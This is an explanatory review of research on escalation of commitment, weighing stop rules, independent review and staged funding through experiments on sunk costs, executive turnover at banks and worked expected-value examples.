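# Stop rules, independent review and staged funding as remedies for escalation of commitment, in business, in war and in a state's use of AI

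## Escalation of commitment and the three proposed remedies

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when stopping would be better. The resources can be money, time, soldiers or a politician's standing. Management researchers and psychologists have studied the pattern since the 1970s, mostly by giving people invented business decisions, and for decades many of them considered it one of the most robust decision errors their field had found. A government can face the same decision about whether to reinforce a failing offensive, or whether its army should keep using an AI system that has performed badly.

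Escalation often involves sunk costs, which are costs already incurred that no later decision can recover. Senator Jim Sasser argued in November 1981 that ending a project at a late stage would waste the money already invested in it. But that money was gone either way, so the decision should have depended only on whether the remaining spending would buy something worth more than it cost. Researchers call the tendency to continue because of past spending the sunk cost effect. It overlaps with escalation but is not the same, because people can escalate to protect their reputation when little money has been spent, and past spending can influence them before any bad news has arrived.

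### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, then at Northwestern University, started this line of research with an experiment reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students each play a manager at a company with falling income. The directors had agreed to put an extra $10 million into one of two product lines, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Five years later in the story, the company had another $20 million, which the student could divide between the two lines in any proportion.

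Staw varied who made the first choice and how it turned out. Some students picked the line that received the first $10 million and had to justify the choice briefly, while others read that somebody else had picked it. Some then learned that the chosen line had kept losing money while the other had turned profitable, and others learned the reverse. Staw measured how much of the $20 million each of the four groups gave to the line that had received the first money. Students who had chosen the line themselves and then learned it was failing gave it the most, far more than students who learned of the same failure but had read that somebody else chose the line.

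The comparison between choosers and inheritors matters more here than the size of the allocations. The students had figures for past income, which do not show what another million would earn in either line, and a manager could sensibly think that the weaker line needed the money more. So a large allocation to a failing line is not in itself a mistake. But who made the earlier decision has no bearing on future returns, so choosers and inheritors with the same figures should divide the money the same way on average.

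### Why people might escalate

Staw's own explanation was self-justification, meaning that people who chose a failing option keep funding it because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the earlier money. A later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), described how this can become a cycle. People who have suffered a setback can often hope to recoup the loss by committing more to the same course, so each loss can lead to a larger commitment.

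Loss framing can lead people to escalate even when pride plays no part. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people measure outcomes from a reference point and take more risk when every option looks like a loss. A manager who measures from the original budget sees stopping as a certain loss and continuing as a gamble that might erase it.

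*Preference-based escalation*, by Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on self-justification. People who chose a line usually prefer it, whereas some of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other line. Their low allocations pull down the inheriting group's average, so a gap opens between the groups even if nobody is justifying an earlier decision.

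People also persist more when a project is near completion, and sometimes they are right to, since a small final expense can deliver most of the project's value. Other people's reactions may matter too. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that observers trust decision makers who escalate. A leader who stops a failing project may therefore lose standing even when everyone can see that continuing isn't worth the expense.

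### How the finding has held up

Experiments cast doubt on Staw's result early on. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which Staw had seen the most escalation (own choice, bad outcome) and observed none. Subjects of some personality types cut funding to the division they had chosen, and the others gave the two divisions similar amounts. Because no group inherited the earlier choice, the study could test the size of the allocation but not the gap that Staw reported. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons with 365 subjects on advertising and product-design decisions and found little evidence of escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed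 to escalation, but that people could escalate without them.

The closest published repetition of Staw's procedure is a Polish study, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021). The researchers translated the original scenario, recruited 425 people and excluded those who finished the survey suspiciously quickly or slowly. This left 365, about one and a half times Staw's sample, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between groups (d = 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Participants gave somewhat more money to lines that had done well than to lines that had done badly (p = 0.018), though the outcome explained under 2% of the variation. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83). Staw's effect should have appeared as an interaction between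 making the choice and seeing it turn out badly, but the study detected none (p = 0.70).

Several design choices affect how much this replication should count against Staw. Białek and colleagues paid nobody according to their decisions and did not check that participants had understood the scenario. They did consider whether participants lacked motivation. An unmotivated person would probably split the money evenly, but only 40 people did, and removing them changed almost nothing. A more interesting difference is that the Polish participants did not have to justify their first choice. Białek and colleagues dropped that step because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it and because writing a justification also improves memory for the material. Yet if self-justification is the cause, having people state their reasons could be part of what produces the effect, and the replication would have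 removed it. Dropping the step also makes the experiment less like real projects, whose sponsors nearly always have to argue for them in writing.

In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) studied escalation with the methods of experimental economics, which normally involve paying participants according to their decisions. They varied whether participants were responsible for the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether that news came with a gain or a loss. Responsibility and financial loss each changed how participants reacted to bad news, and men and women also reacted differently.

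The most recent test, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in June 2025. The researchers preregistered their replications, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and reported partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one mixed result (from 2022), one failure (the Polish study) and no clear success. The responsibility effect is probably real under some conditions, but nobody has established which, and it is less dependable than its reputation suggests.

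The sunk cost effect has support beyond Staw's experiment. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by doing a real task, then offered to swap it for one that was at least as good in every respect and better in some. They found that 23% kept the lottery they had worked for. Attachment to things one already owns, which economists call the endowment effect, accounted for only about a third of this. However, Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the opposite when they made actual choices. Answers to hypothetical scenarios are therefore an unreliable guide to how far a real sponsor will go.

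### When continuing is reasonable

Continuing after bad news is not always escalation. Suppose a project has already cost 80 and needs 40 more, with a 30% chance of then producing a result worth 100 and a 70% chance of producing nothing. Continuing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, against 0 for stopping. The 80 is irrelevant because it is gone either way. The sponsor loses 80 in total by stopping and 90 on average by continuing.

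Now suppose that the first 5 of the remaining 40 buys a test that settles whether the project will work. With probability 0.3 the result is good, and the sponsor spends the other 35 to get 100. With probability 0.7 it is bad, and the sponsor stops, having lost only the 5. The plan is worth 0.3 × (100 − 35) − 5 = 14.5. The project, its prospects and its total cost are the same as before, but carrying on is now the best option instead of a mistake. Spending the 40 in one go is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%, while buying the test first is worthwhile if the chance is above about 8%.

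The gain depends on a bad result actually ending the project. A sponsor can describe almost any further payment as a test, and if the other 35 follows whatever the test shows, the value is −10 again. (The test also has to be accurate. One that often passes failing projects is worth less, and at some error rate it is not worth 5.)

A project that will lose money overall can still be worth finishing. Suppose 80 has been spent, finishing would cost another 30, and the result is certain to be worth 100. Finishing would then gain 70, even though the whole project would have cost 110. This is the sound part of the argument that a project should be finished because it is nearly complete. The argument fails when new costs keep appearing as the end approaches, so that each year the project seems to need only 30 more.

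Abandoning a promising project too early is also a mistake, and it does not offset the mistake of persisting with a failing one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the two errors had distinct effects on how far the managers escalated in a later project. A good remedy has to make people stop the right projects, since one that merely made them stop more often could do harm.

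### What each remedy changes

Researchers have proposed three main remedies for escalation of commitment. Stop rules change when decision-makers choose the criterion for stopping, independent review changes who applies it, and staged funding changes how much money depends on each decision.

A stop rule is a condition, written down before anyone knows the results, under which people are to abandon or suspend a project or system. In the example, the sponsor could write at the outset that the project ends if its chance of success falls below 40%. A sponsor who chose the threshold after spending the 80 would already know that the chance was 30%, and might find good reasons to set the threshold at 25%. Setting it early prevents this. However, this particular rule would also end the project before the test worth 14.5, so there needs to be a waiver, which is a named official's decision to continue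 although a stop rule has been met. Waivers let people correct a bad rule, but a sponsor can also use one to continue a project that should end.

Independent review is evaluation by people who did not sponsor the project, do not report to the sponsor and do not gain from its continuing. The weak point in the example is the 30% estimate, not the formula. A sponsor who honestly puts the chance of success at 50% gets +10 and continues without considering the 80. Someone with no stake may arrive at a different estimate. Of the three remedies, this one relies most on Staw's responsibility effect, so the mixed replications weaken the case for it most. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a functioning organization instead of a classroom and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues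 are right that preference drives the effect, changing the person will not be enough, because a reviewer who liked the project from the beginning will probably behave much as its sponsor does.

Staged funding means releasing money in parts, each after a new decision based on what the last part showed. It turns the single payment of 40 into 5 and then 35. Much depends on whether the project stops or continues when nobody makes a decision. A default to stop may be right, because it ends a failing project even if nobody looks at it. But it could make the people who do look keener to continue, because it makes continuing look like the action and stopping like the inaction. In four experiments, Feldman and Wong found that people who receive bad news want to do something, and that they escalate more when the choice is framed this way (d = 0.37).

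All of this assumes that stopping costs nothing further. That is often roughly true of a product line, but less true of a system that people use every day, which needs a fallback system or procedure to take over when it stops. If the lack of a fallback made stopping cost 15, continuing at −10 would be the better of two bad options, and a stop rule, reviewer or funding stage that ended the project would make things worse.

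## Experiments with stop rules set in advance

A stop rule helps only if people obey it once the results are bad, and the people who have to obey it are often the ones who wanted the project. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and marketing researchers have run a fairly small number of experiments to test whether people obey such rules. In most of them, participants were given a business case in which an investment had gone wrong, and the researchers compared those who had a rule or some other aid with those who had neither. Minimum targets led people to cut funding in one experiment but made them more likely to continue in another.

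### Six techniques compared

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, made the first direct comparison of ways to reduce commitment to a losing investment. They thought a technique might work by easing people's need to justify their earlier choice, or by making people judge the evidence more accurately. They measured how much money participants put into an investment after receiving bad news about it. The table gives the six techniques and their results, following the summary by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

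| Technique | What it involved | Investment after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Participants set target levels; missing them would mean a change of policy | Lower |
| Less threatening failure | Simonson and Staw played down the need to justify the earlier choice | Lower |
| Accountability for process | Participants expected others to judge how well they made the decision | Lower |
| Accountability for outcome | Participants expected others to judge how well their first investment turned out | Higher |
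| Thorough analysis | Participants listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding | Not clearly lower |
| Decisions as a sign of ability | Participants heard that their decisions were reliable indicators of their abilities | Not clearly lower |

In these experiments, setting minimum targets improved judgement, but thorough analysis did little to help. People who list pros and cons can still give the pros more weight, whereas setting a minimum makes them decide beforehand which fact will count against the project.

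The accountability results have not held up. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to the original and did not find its effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability manipulation. FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Deescalation strategies*. This matters because Pala and colleagues had treated the gap between process and outcome accountability as evidence that self-justification causes escalation.

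Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not set out to test the minimum targets in their failed replication. Theirs is the only replication that FORRT lists, so the result for minimum targets still rests on the original study. Their failure to replicate other effects from that study is a mild reason to doubt this result too.

### Self-written rules and imposed rules

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, and the researchers tested five aids that might reduce it.

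Two of the aids supplied better information. One drew attention to the uncertainties and possible bad outcomes, and the other to opportunity cost, meaning what the same money could earn elsewhere. Two more had executives commit in advance to a stop rule, either one they wrote themselves or one that was already fixed. The fifth aid, which the researchers called decision decoupling, had a new person decide whether to stop.

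Better information and a self-written rule did little to reduce the bias. The new decision maker helped most, and the fixed rule helped almost as much. None of the five aids eliminated the bias. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) later reopened the question of whether a replacement is necessary.

The executives in Boulding and colleagues' study set their own stopping thresholds early and still continued too often. Setting a rule early therefore isn't enough, at least when the same person writes and applies it.

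Simonson and Staw's participants also set their own minimum targets, and these reduced how much money they invested. This result may conflict less than it seems to with that of Boulding and colleagues, who asked the executives to decide whether to stop, because investment can fall a good deal while a project carries on. Missing a target in Simonson and Staw's study also meant only a "change in policy", which is easier to accept than withdrawing a product. Setting their own targets may do more to make people cautious than to make them quit.

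### How managers get round their own rules

According to Pala and colleagues' summary, Boulding and colleagues concluded that managers distort information to justify their commitment. This would explain why better information helped so little, since managers could distort that too. The procedures that relied least on the manager's reading of the information worked best. Boulding and colleagues also concluded that managers keep escalating if they believe they can control the uncertainties themselves.

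Suppose a manager launches a product and writes that she will withdraw it if it is not on course for a 20% market share by the third year. After one year the share is 12%. She can argue that this is on course by pointing, perhaps correctly, to a competitor's temporary price cut or an advertising campaign that has only just started. Because she decides what "on course" means, she can keep the product without openly breaking her rule. She could also have weakened the rule when she wrote it, by choosing 20% when she expected 35% and thought the threshold would never matter.

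If head office had instead required her to withdraw the product at any share below 15% after twelve months, she would have had much less to interpret. She could not have set the number conveniently low, and other people would have known it and seen that the product had missed it. She could still have argued about how to define the market, or asked for an exception, which may be part of why the fixed rule reduced the executives' bias without removing it.

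Why managers misread bad news is less clear. Self-justification is one possible reason, but an experiment by Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin in 2006 suggested another. They found that people escalated because they held on to their early optimism when new information contradicted it, not because they were responsible for the first decision. If so, a manager can evade a stop rule without any wish to protect her reputation, because she believes the product will recover and interprets the rule accordingly.

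Information may sometimes help, however. Pala and colleagues told business students that they were directors who supported a discounting strategy at a supermarket chain, then gave them bad news about it. Some students also received a diagram of how the factors affecting the business influence one another, and others a plain list of the factors. Students without either aid then invested an average of about €624,000 of a possible €1 million, compared with €489,000 for those with the list and €433,000 for those with the diagram. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.061), and the diagram did not do significantly better than the list. Even the unaided students had cut their investment by about €150,000 after the bad news, so people in this setting were already responding to it.

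### When a minimum encourages people to continue

A more recent experiment also casts doubt on imposed rules. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) adapted Boulding and colleagues' materials for 128 MBA students with an average of 8.6 years of work experience. The case was about a company that made emission valves for cars. Half of the students decided whether to launch a new valve and then managed it, while the others took charge of the valve two years after someone else had launched it. Liang told half of each group that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%. All the students then learned that the share had been 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two, and decided whether to continue.

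Liang repeated the experiment with 129 other students and worse results for the project. The minimum was now 10%, and the instructions stated that the company should end the project if the share fell below it. The share fell from 11% to 9.5%. The table gives the percentage of students who chose to continue.

| Student's role | Did Liang state a minimum? | Share of 23.75%, minimum 25% | Share of 9.5%, minimum 10% |
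|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the product | Yes | 76.7% | 65% |
| Launched the product | No | 66.7% | 60% |
| Took it over | Yes | 68.8% | 56% |
| Took it over | No | 35.5% | 25% |

The product had missed its minimum in both experiments, so following the rule meant stopping. Most of the students who knew about the minimum continued anyway, and they did so at a higher rate than the students who didn't know about it (72.6% against 50.8% in the first experiment, 60% against 42.9% in the second).

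Liang argues that the minimum becomes a goal in its own right. Students who didn't know the minimum compared 23.75% with the company's original plan and saw a failure, while those who knew it compared 23.75% with 25% and saw a near miss. People tend to try harder when a goal is close. The students' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who took the product over, students who knew the minimum rated the results as less bad (4.64 against 5.44 on a nine-point scale) and the goal as easier to reach (5.57 against 4.53).

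But the students may also have been reasoning sensibly. A company that sets its minimum at 25% tells its managers that 25% would be acceptable, so a share of 23.75% looks nearly acceptable. A manager who doesn't know the minimum has good reason to be more pessimistic. To separate the two explanations, Liang would have needed a group whose result was far below the minimum. In both experiments the result fell short by one twentieth of the minimum, and Liang acknowledges that the study does not establish how close a result must be for the effect to appear.

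The effect is also clear only among the students who took the product over, where knowing the minimum roughly doubled the percentage who continued. The students who had launched it correspond to the sponsors that stop rules are mainly meant to restrain, and among them the differences were small and not significant. The first experiment had 30 students in each launching group, and its data are compatible with effects ranging from a decrease of about 13 points in the percentage who continued to an increase of about 33. The second experiment needs extra caution because Liang had 121 students left after excluding those who refused to launch, but the reported percentages and test statistics are consistent with a total of only 94 answers.

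The minimum cancelled the benefit of a new decision maker, which seems to be the most important result for the design of remedies. Students who took over the product without knowing of a minimum were much more willing to stop than those who had launched it, but students who took over knowing the minimum behaved almost like the launchers. In a near miss, an organization that gives an independent reviewer a threshold could therefore benefit less from the two remedies together than from the reviewer alone.

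Some older evidence supports this. Liang cites an experiment by Kernan and Lord (1989) in which people with explicit goals committed more as feedback went from mildly to moderately bad, and pulled back only when it became severe. This is worrying for a stop rule, because a project that is slowly getting worse will usually pass through the moderately bad range before it reaches the severe one.

These results don't prove that imposed rules fail in general. Boulding and colleagues' executives committed to their rule in advance. Liang's students only learned that a minimum existed, and those who took over the product had no part in accepting it. Liang still recommends that companies use stop rules and train new decision makers to commit to them. Companies may not be doing this yet, since Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues (2014) that found no product team that reported using stop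 rules.

### Plans to act and plans to think again

Some people break a stop rule because they dispute that its condition holds. Others fail to notice that it holds, or notice and put off acting. Psychologists have studied a technique for addressing these last two failures called an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Naming the situation in advance makes people quicker to recognize it, and linking it to a response makes them more likely to carry the response out. The Y can be an action, such as stopping, or a decision to think again.

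*Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes a 2007 study in which Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen compared two kinds of plan. Participants took a knowledge test and could use different strategies. Some planned to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback, and others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. After each question, the researchers gave everyone invented feedback suggesting that performance was improving or getting worse, and they gave a summary at the end of a block of questions.

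Participants who had planned to switch did so after a bad summary, whether or not their recent answers had been improving. Those who had planned to think switched only if the summary was bad and their recent answers were getting worse, and were less willing to switch if their answers had been improving.

Which plan is better depends on whether a recent improvement is real. If it is, the plan to switch makes people abandon a strategy that is starting to work. If the improvement is noise, or if a hopeful sponsor can always find some improvement to point to, the plan to think gives people a reason to continue. The experiment cannot show which plan is better, because the feedback was invented and neither choice was correct.

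In an experiment by Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), groups acted as city councillors who repeatedly decided how much public money to put into building a kindergarten, with news of its progress in between. Some groups planned that before each decision they would judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for the earlier decisions. These groups escalated their commitment less. The plan resembles an inexpensive imitation of independent review, in which the same people try to think like outsiders. It is not a stop rule, because it doesn't specify when to stop. The decisions were hypothetical, so it is unclear how well the plan would work for real councillors whose constituents remember who proposed the project.

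Doerflinger and colleagues tested an even less specific plan. In their first experiment, 83 people went through a version of Staw's scenario, including the written justification for the first choice of division. Before starting, half of them formed the plan "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!", pictured it and wrote it out three times.

The group that had made the plan and then received bad news put less into its original division than the other three groups combined (p = 0.03, d = 0.59, a medium-sized difference). However, a plan that makes people respond to evidence should have more effect after bad news than after good news, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.57). Doerflinger and colleagues concede that the better reading is that the plan made people invest less whatever the news was. The participants who made no plan did not escalate in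 the ordinary sense either, since those who received bad news invested about as much as those who received good news.

Doerflinger and colleagues then replaced the business case with simplified poker, played for small sums of real money. After choosing to play a hand, participants paid an increasing amount to uncover each of four further cards, and could give up at any point, losing what they had already put in. The opponent's cards were visible, so the researchers could calculate the exact chance of losing at every decision. One group planned to deliberate when the situation looked bad, and another planned to decide quickly and spontaneously. A third experiment, also with cards, added a group with no plan. In both card experiments, the plan to deliberate made people less inclined to stick with a failing hand. In one respect I would give these results more weight than those from the business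 case, because the bad news was real and ignoring it could lose participants money.

### Which properties of a rule mattered

Boulding and colleagues' comparison suggests that it matters who writes the rule, but people who write their own can also make it vaguer or set the threshold lower. A fixed rule may have worked better because an outsider wrote it, or because it was stricter or clearer. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group of managers rules that other managers had written for themselves. If those rules also failed, the problem would lie in their content, and if they worked, it would lie in managers applying their own rules.

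Specific wording helps, but most students ignored Liang's 25% threshold, which was as specific as a rule can be. A precise number mainly makes it obvious to other people that a project has missed its threshold, which is of little use if nobody else is looking or if the decision maker can continue without explaining why. It also creates near misses. If a company can measure market share only to within two points, 23.75% is not clear evidence of a share below 25%. The company should settle this when it writes the rule, for example by stating that a measured share below 25% ends the project whatever the margin of error. If it waits until the result arrives, it will be discussing measurement error with a sponsor who has a strong motive to blame the miss on it.

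The remaining choice is whether a missed threshold should end the project or start a discussion. Pala and colleagues object to fixed stopping conditions because such conditions make it harder to find out, while a project is running, what has gone wrong. Their objection is strong when the discussion would be a good one. Suppose 100 projects have missed their thresholds. If continued, 30 would each earn 15 and the other 70 would each lose 10. Ending them all is worth 0, and continuing them all is worth 30 × 15 − 70 × 10 = −250.

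Suppose the sponsors discuss each project and end 20 of the 70 bad ones and 3 of the 30 good ones. The result is 27 × 15 − 50 × 10 = −95, which is better than continuing every project but worse than ending them all. If people with better judgement ended 55 of the bad projects and 6 of the good ones, the result would be 24 × 15 − 15 × 10 = 210. In this example, discussion beats an automatic stop only when the people involved can tell the good projects from the bad ones. Being more willing to stop is not enough, since ending half of the projects at random would still lose 125.

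## Experiments and bank records on replacing the person who decides

Organizational researchers had long advised companies to replace managers halfway through a project or to have different people make the early and late decisions. They were doing so well before the 1997 experiments, in which a new decision maker helped more than any other aid. Banks provide a test of this advice outside the laboratory, because they lend constantly, some of the loans go bad, and the executives in charge change.

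### Bad loans after a change of executive

A bank can acknowledge a bad loan by setting money aside for the loss it expects (a provision) or by removing the loan from its books as unrecoverable (a write-off). An executive who is committed to a borrower can put off both. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) predicted that banks would become less committed to problem loans when their senior managers changed. In data from 132 California banks over nine years, they found that executive turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks replaced executives because of losses they had already declared.

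However, this doesn't rule out that losses a bank had not yet declared led to the executive's departure. A board might learn informally that its loans are worse than the accounts show, dismiss the executive and have the successor declare the losses. The board's discovery would then have caused both the departure and the write-offs. In *Escalation of commitment and CEO departures*, a study of more than 3,000 US firms between 1992 and 2018, Chulkov and Barron describe this sequence, in which a firm discovers that an executive has been escalating, fires him and then cuts back. Lower down in banks, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) found in *Credit and Punishment* that nearly 1,500 Wall Street bankers were more likely to leave after a default, bankruptcy or downgrade among their borrowers. The California records therefore can't show how much of the change came from the new person.

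India's government-owned banks allow a cleaner comparison because their chief executives leave at 60, the retirement age for all government employees, however the bank is doing. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 of these retirements from 2002 onwards, comparing each bank with other government banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter. Provisions as a share of income rose by 8.5% in the new chief executive's first quarter but had not risen in the predecessor's last quarter. This is fairly good evidence that changing the person makes a bank recognize more losses.

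New executives might do this for selfish reasons, since they can blame early losses on a predecessor and make their own later results look better. Sarkar and colleagues found that the extra provisions mostly anticipated loans that did go bad later, so the new chief executives were not simply inventing losses. But they also cut lending by 7.04% in the year of the change. If they had been cleaning up after their predecessors, much of this cut should have come from "evergreened" loans, which are new loans that let a struggling borrower keep up payments on old ones, but it did not.

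Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives were mainly protecting themselves, because they knew little about the risks they had inherited and did not want to be blamed for them. They also point out that share prices fell by 1.7% over the three days around the announcement of the new chief's results. I find this less persuasive than the cut in lending, since investors could have marked a bank down because it had revealed real losses. (Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which investors reacted well to such news.)

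### Newcomers and sponsors in experiments

A cautious newcomer can also take money away from projects that are doing well. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 400 online participants went through Staw's procedure. The table shows how much of the $20 million they gave, on average, to the line that had been funded earlier.

| Who chose the line first | After good results | After bad results |
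|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Somebody else | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

Participants who had chosen the line gave it more money than newcomers did (d = 0.41, p < 0.001), and the gap did not depend detectably on whether the line's results were good or bad (p = 0.27). It was $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. Bad results reduced the choosers' allocation by $3.08 million and the newcomers' by $2.03 million. So the newcomers were less attached to the earlier choice but no better at telling a failing line from a successful one. On this evidence, an organization that replaced its decision makers would spend somewhat less on failing projects but cut its support for good ones by at least as much.

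Dunegan and colleagues tested 123 managers at an international engineering firm, using a case that the firm's management had helped to write. The managers imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000 of it, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of earning back the whole $100,000 and an 80% chance of earning back nothing. Half of the managers read that they had authorized the money themselves, and the others read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision to authorize it showed good judgement, and others read that it showed poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to spend the $40,000.

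| Who authorized the money | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Managers new to the project stopped more often than sponsors who had been praised, but less often than sponsors who had been criticized. Overall, 50% of the sponsors and 45% of the newcomers continued, which is why Dunegan and colleagues called their support for bringing in a new decision maker conditional.

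They also asked each manager for the lowest chance of winning the sale that would justify the spending. The break-even point is 40%, because $40,000 buys a chance at $100,000. Newcomers came closest, averaging 41% or 40% depending on what they had read about their predecessor's judgement. Praised sponsors would have gone ahead at 29%, which is too low, and criticized sponsors wanted 49%, which is too high. However, the newcomers' individual answers varied widely, and 26 of the 58 had just taken the gamble at 20%, so they were much less careful than their averages suggest.

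Dunegan and colleagues recommend keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results to them in a negative light. This worked in their experiment partly because everyone received accurate information. In a real firm, the managers who expect criticism often write the reports themselves and could hide bad news to avoid it. Criticism also made sponsors turn down gambles that were worth taking.

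*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) tests the remedy more closely. FORRT's entry on Staw lists its result as mixed and adds that the first of its two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability". This may mean that the benefit of a new decision maker did not last, perhaps because a successor who approves one more payment has a choice of her own to defend at the next decision.

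### Successors who think like the sponsor

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their preference explanation in two experiments. Newcomers who preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much and persisted about as long as the people who had chosen it. Once the researchers took preference into account, responsibility made no further difference.

If this is right, the benefit of a successor depends heavily on where the organization finds one. Suppose people who like a project would put 10 into it after bad news, and people who dislike it would put in 4. If half the staff like it, a successor picked at random puts in 7 on average, compared with the sponsor's 10. If the successor comes from the sponsor's own department, where 90% like the project, the average is 9.4, and replacing the sponsor achieves almost nothing. Organizations often choose successors from such departments, because the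 people who know a project best tend to be those who wanted to work on it.

Personal ties may have a similar effect even when the successor had no opinion about the project. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, ran three experiments in which participants took over from someone whose decision had turned out badly. In one, 55 students read that an earlier participant had invested in a division that then did worse than the alternative. Those who first imagined his thoughts and feelings gave that division more new money than those told to stay objective (d = 0.58). In another, 54 students wrote about a day in a man's life and later learned that he was a hiring manager whose new employee had overrun a budget and failed to secure an important contract. Students told to imagine the day through the manager's eyes gave the employee a better combination of pay rise and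 holiday than those not told to do so (d = 0.59).

The last experiment involved 33 economics students, who should have known that sunk costs are irrelevant. Some wrote about a time they had worked with others and some about a time they had worked alone, then all took over a stranger's failing investment. Those who had written about working with others invested more in it (d = 0.96) and felt worse about themselves after seeing its results. Gunia and colleagues take this as a sign that people justify other people's decisions much as they justify their own.

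These samples are small, and the results of the first two experiments were barely significant (p = 0.04 in both), so the true effects are probably smaller than reported. It is also surprising that a few minutes of writing about teamwork would change how economics students treat a stranger's losses. The general idea is still plausible, since a real successor usually has much stronger ties to her predecessor than these students had to the stranger.

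Gunia and colleagues apply it to the Vietnam War. Lyndon Johnson, who had been John Kennedy's running mate, inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops from him and raised it to 537,000. But Johnson made most of that commitment himself over several years, so his own earlier decisions could explain his later ones just as well.

### What makes a reviewer independent

These studies suggest that an independent reviewer should have had no strong preference for or against the project before the results came in, as well as no part or stake in it. Someone who opposed the project from the start may be quicker to stop it if it is failing, but she would also have stopped it if it had been succeeding. An organization could ask possible reviewers for their opinion of the project before it starts and record their answers.

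The reviewer should have few personal ties to the sponsor. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders, because colleagues can share a department, a university or a habit of working together. A reviewer who expects the sponsor to review her own project next year also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has mentioned it.

The reviewer should not gain from stopping the project or from continuing it. In the earlier example, a project deserves to continue if its chance of success is above 40%. Suppose the reviewer's reputation gains 1 if she approves the project and it succeeds, loses 9 if she approves it and it fails, and stays the same if she stops it. She will approve it only if its chance of success is above 90%. She will stop every project with a chance between 40% and 90%, even though it should continue. The new heads of the Indian banks may have been in roughly this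 position. Organizations could reduce the problem by tracking what happened to stopped projects where possible, for example when a competitor finished something similar.

All of these conditions tend to select people who know little about the project, which is a drawback. Sarkar and colleagues think that new bank chiefs were cautious because a bank's risks are hard to see from outside. They found no such change after retirements at government-owned companies outside finance, where a newcomer can learn the position more easily. A reviewer needs access to the underlying records and the staff who produce them without going through the sponsor, because a reviewer who relies on the sponsor's summary will mostly repeat the sponsor's estimate.

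A reviewer who decides at every stage gradually acquires her own record to defend, so someone else should take over after a decision or two. A sponsor who expects a sceptical reviewer in the second year could understate the first year's costs, so that the project is already under way when the reviewer arrives.

### When the original decision maker does better

In some circumstances, it may be better not to replace anyone. In their 2017 study, *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding and colleagues gave some people the initial information about a project in the form of real options, which treats the project as a series of rights to continue instead of one commitment. A company that pays for a market test, for example, buys the right to launch the product afterwards but has no duty to do so. People who had first seen a project in this form later treated bad news as more negative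 and more important, and they escalated less. Boulding and colleagues concluded that an organization using this format does better to keep its original decision maker.

This is probably because such a person approved the project knowing which event would decide its future. In the earlier example, a sponsor who spends 5 on a test before committing another 35 has already accepted that a bad result ends the project. Stopping then follows the plan she approved, so she doesn't have to reverse her decision. A newcomer who sees only the bad result may treat it as one disappointing fact among many.

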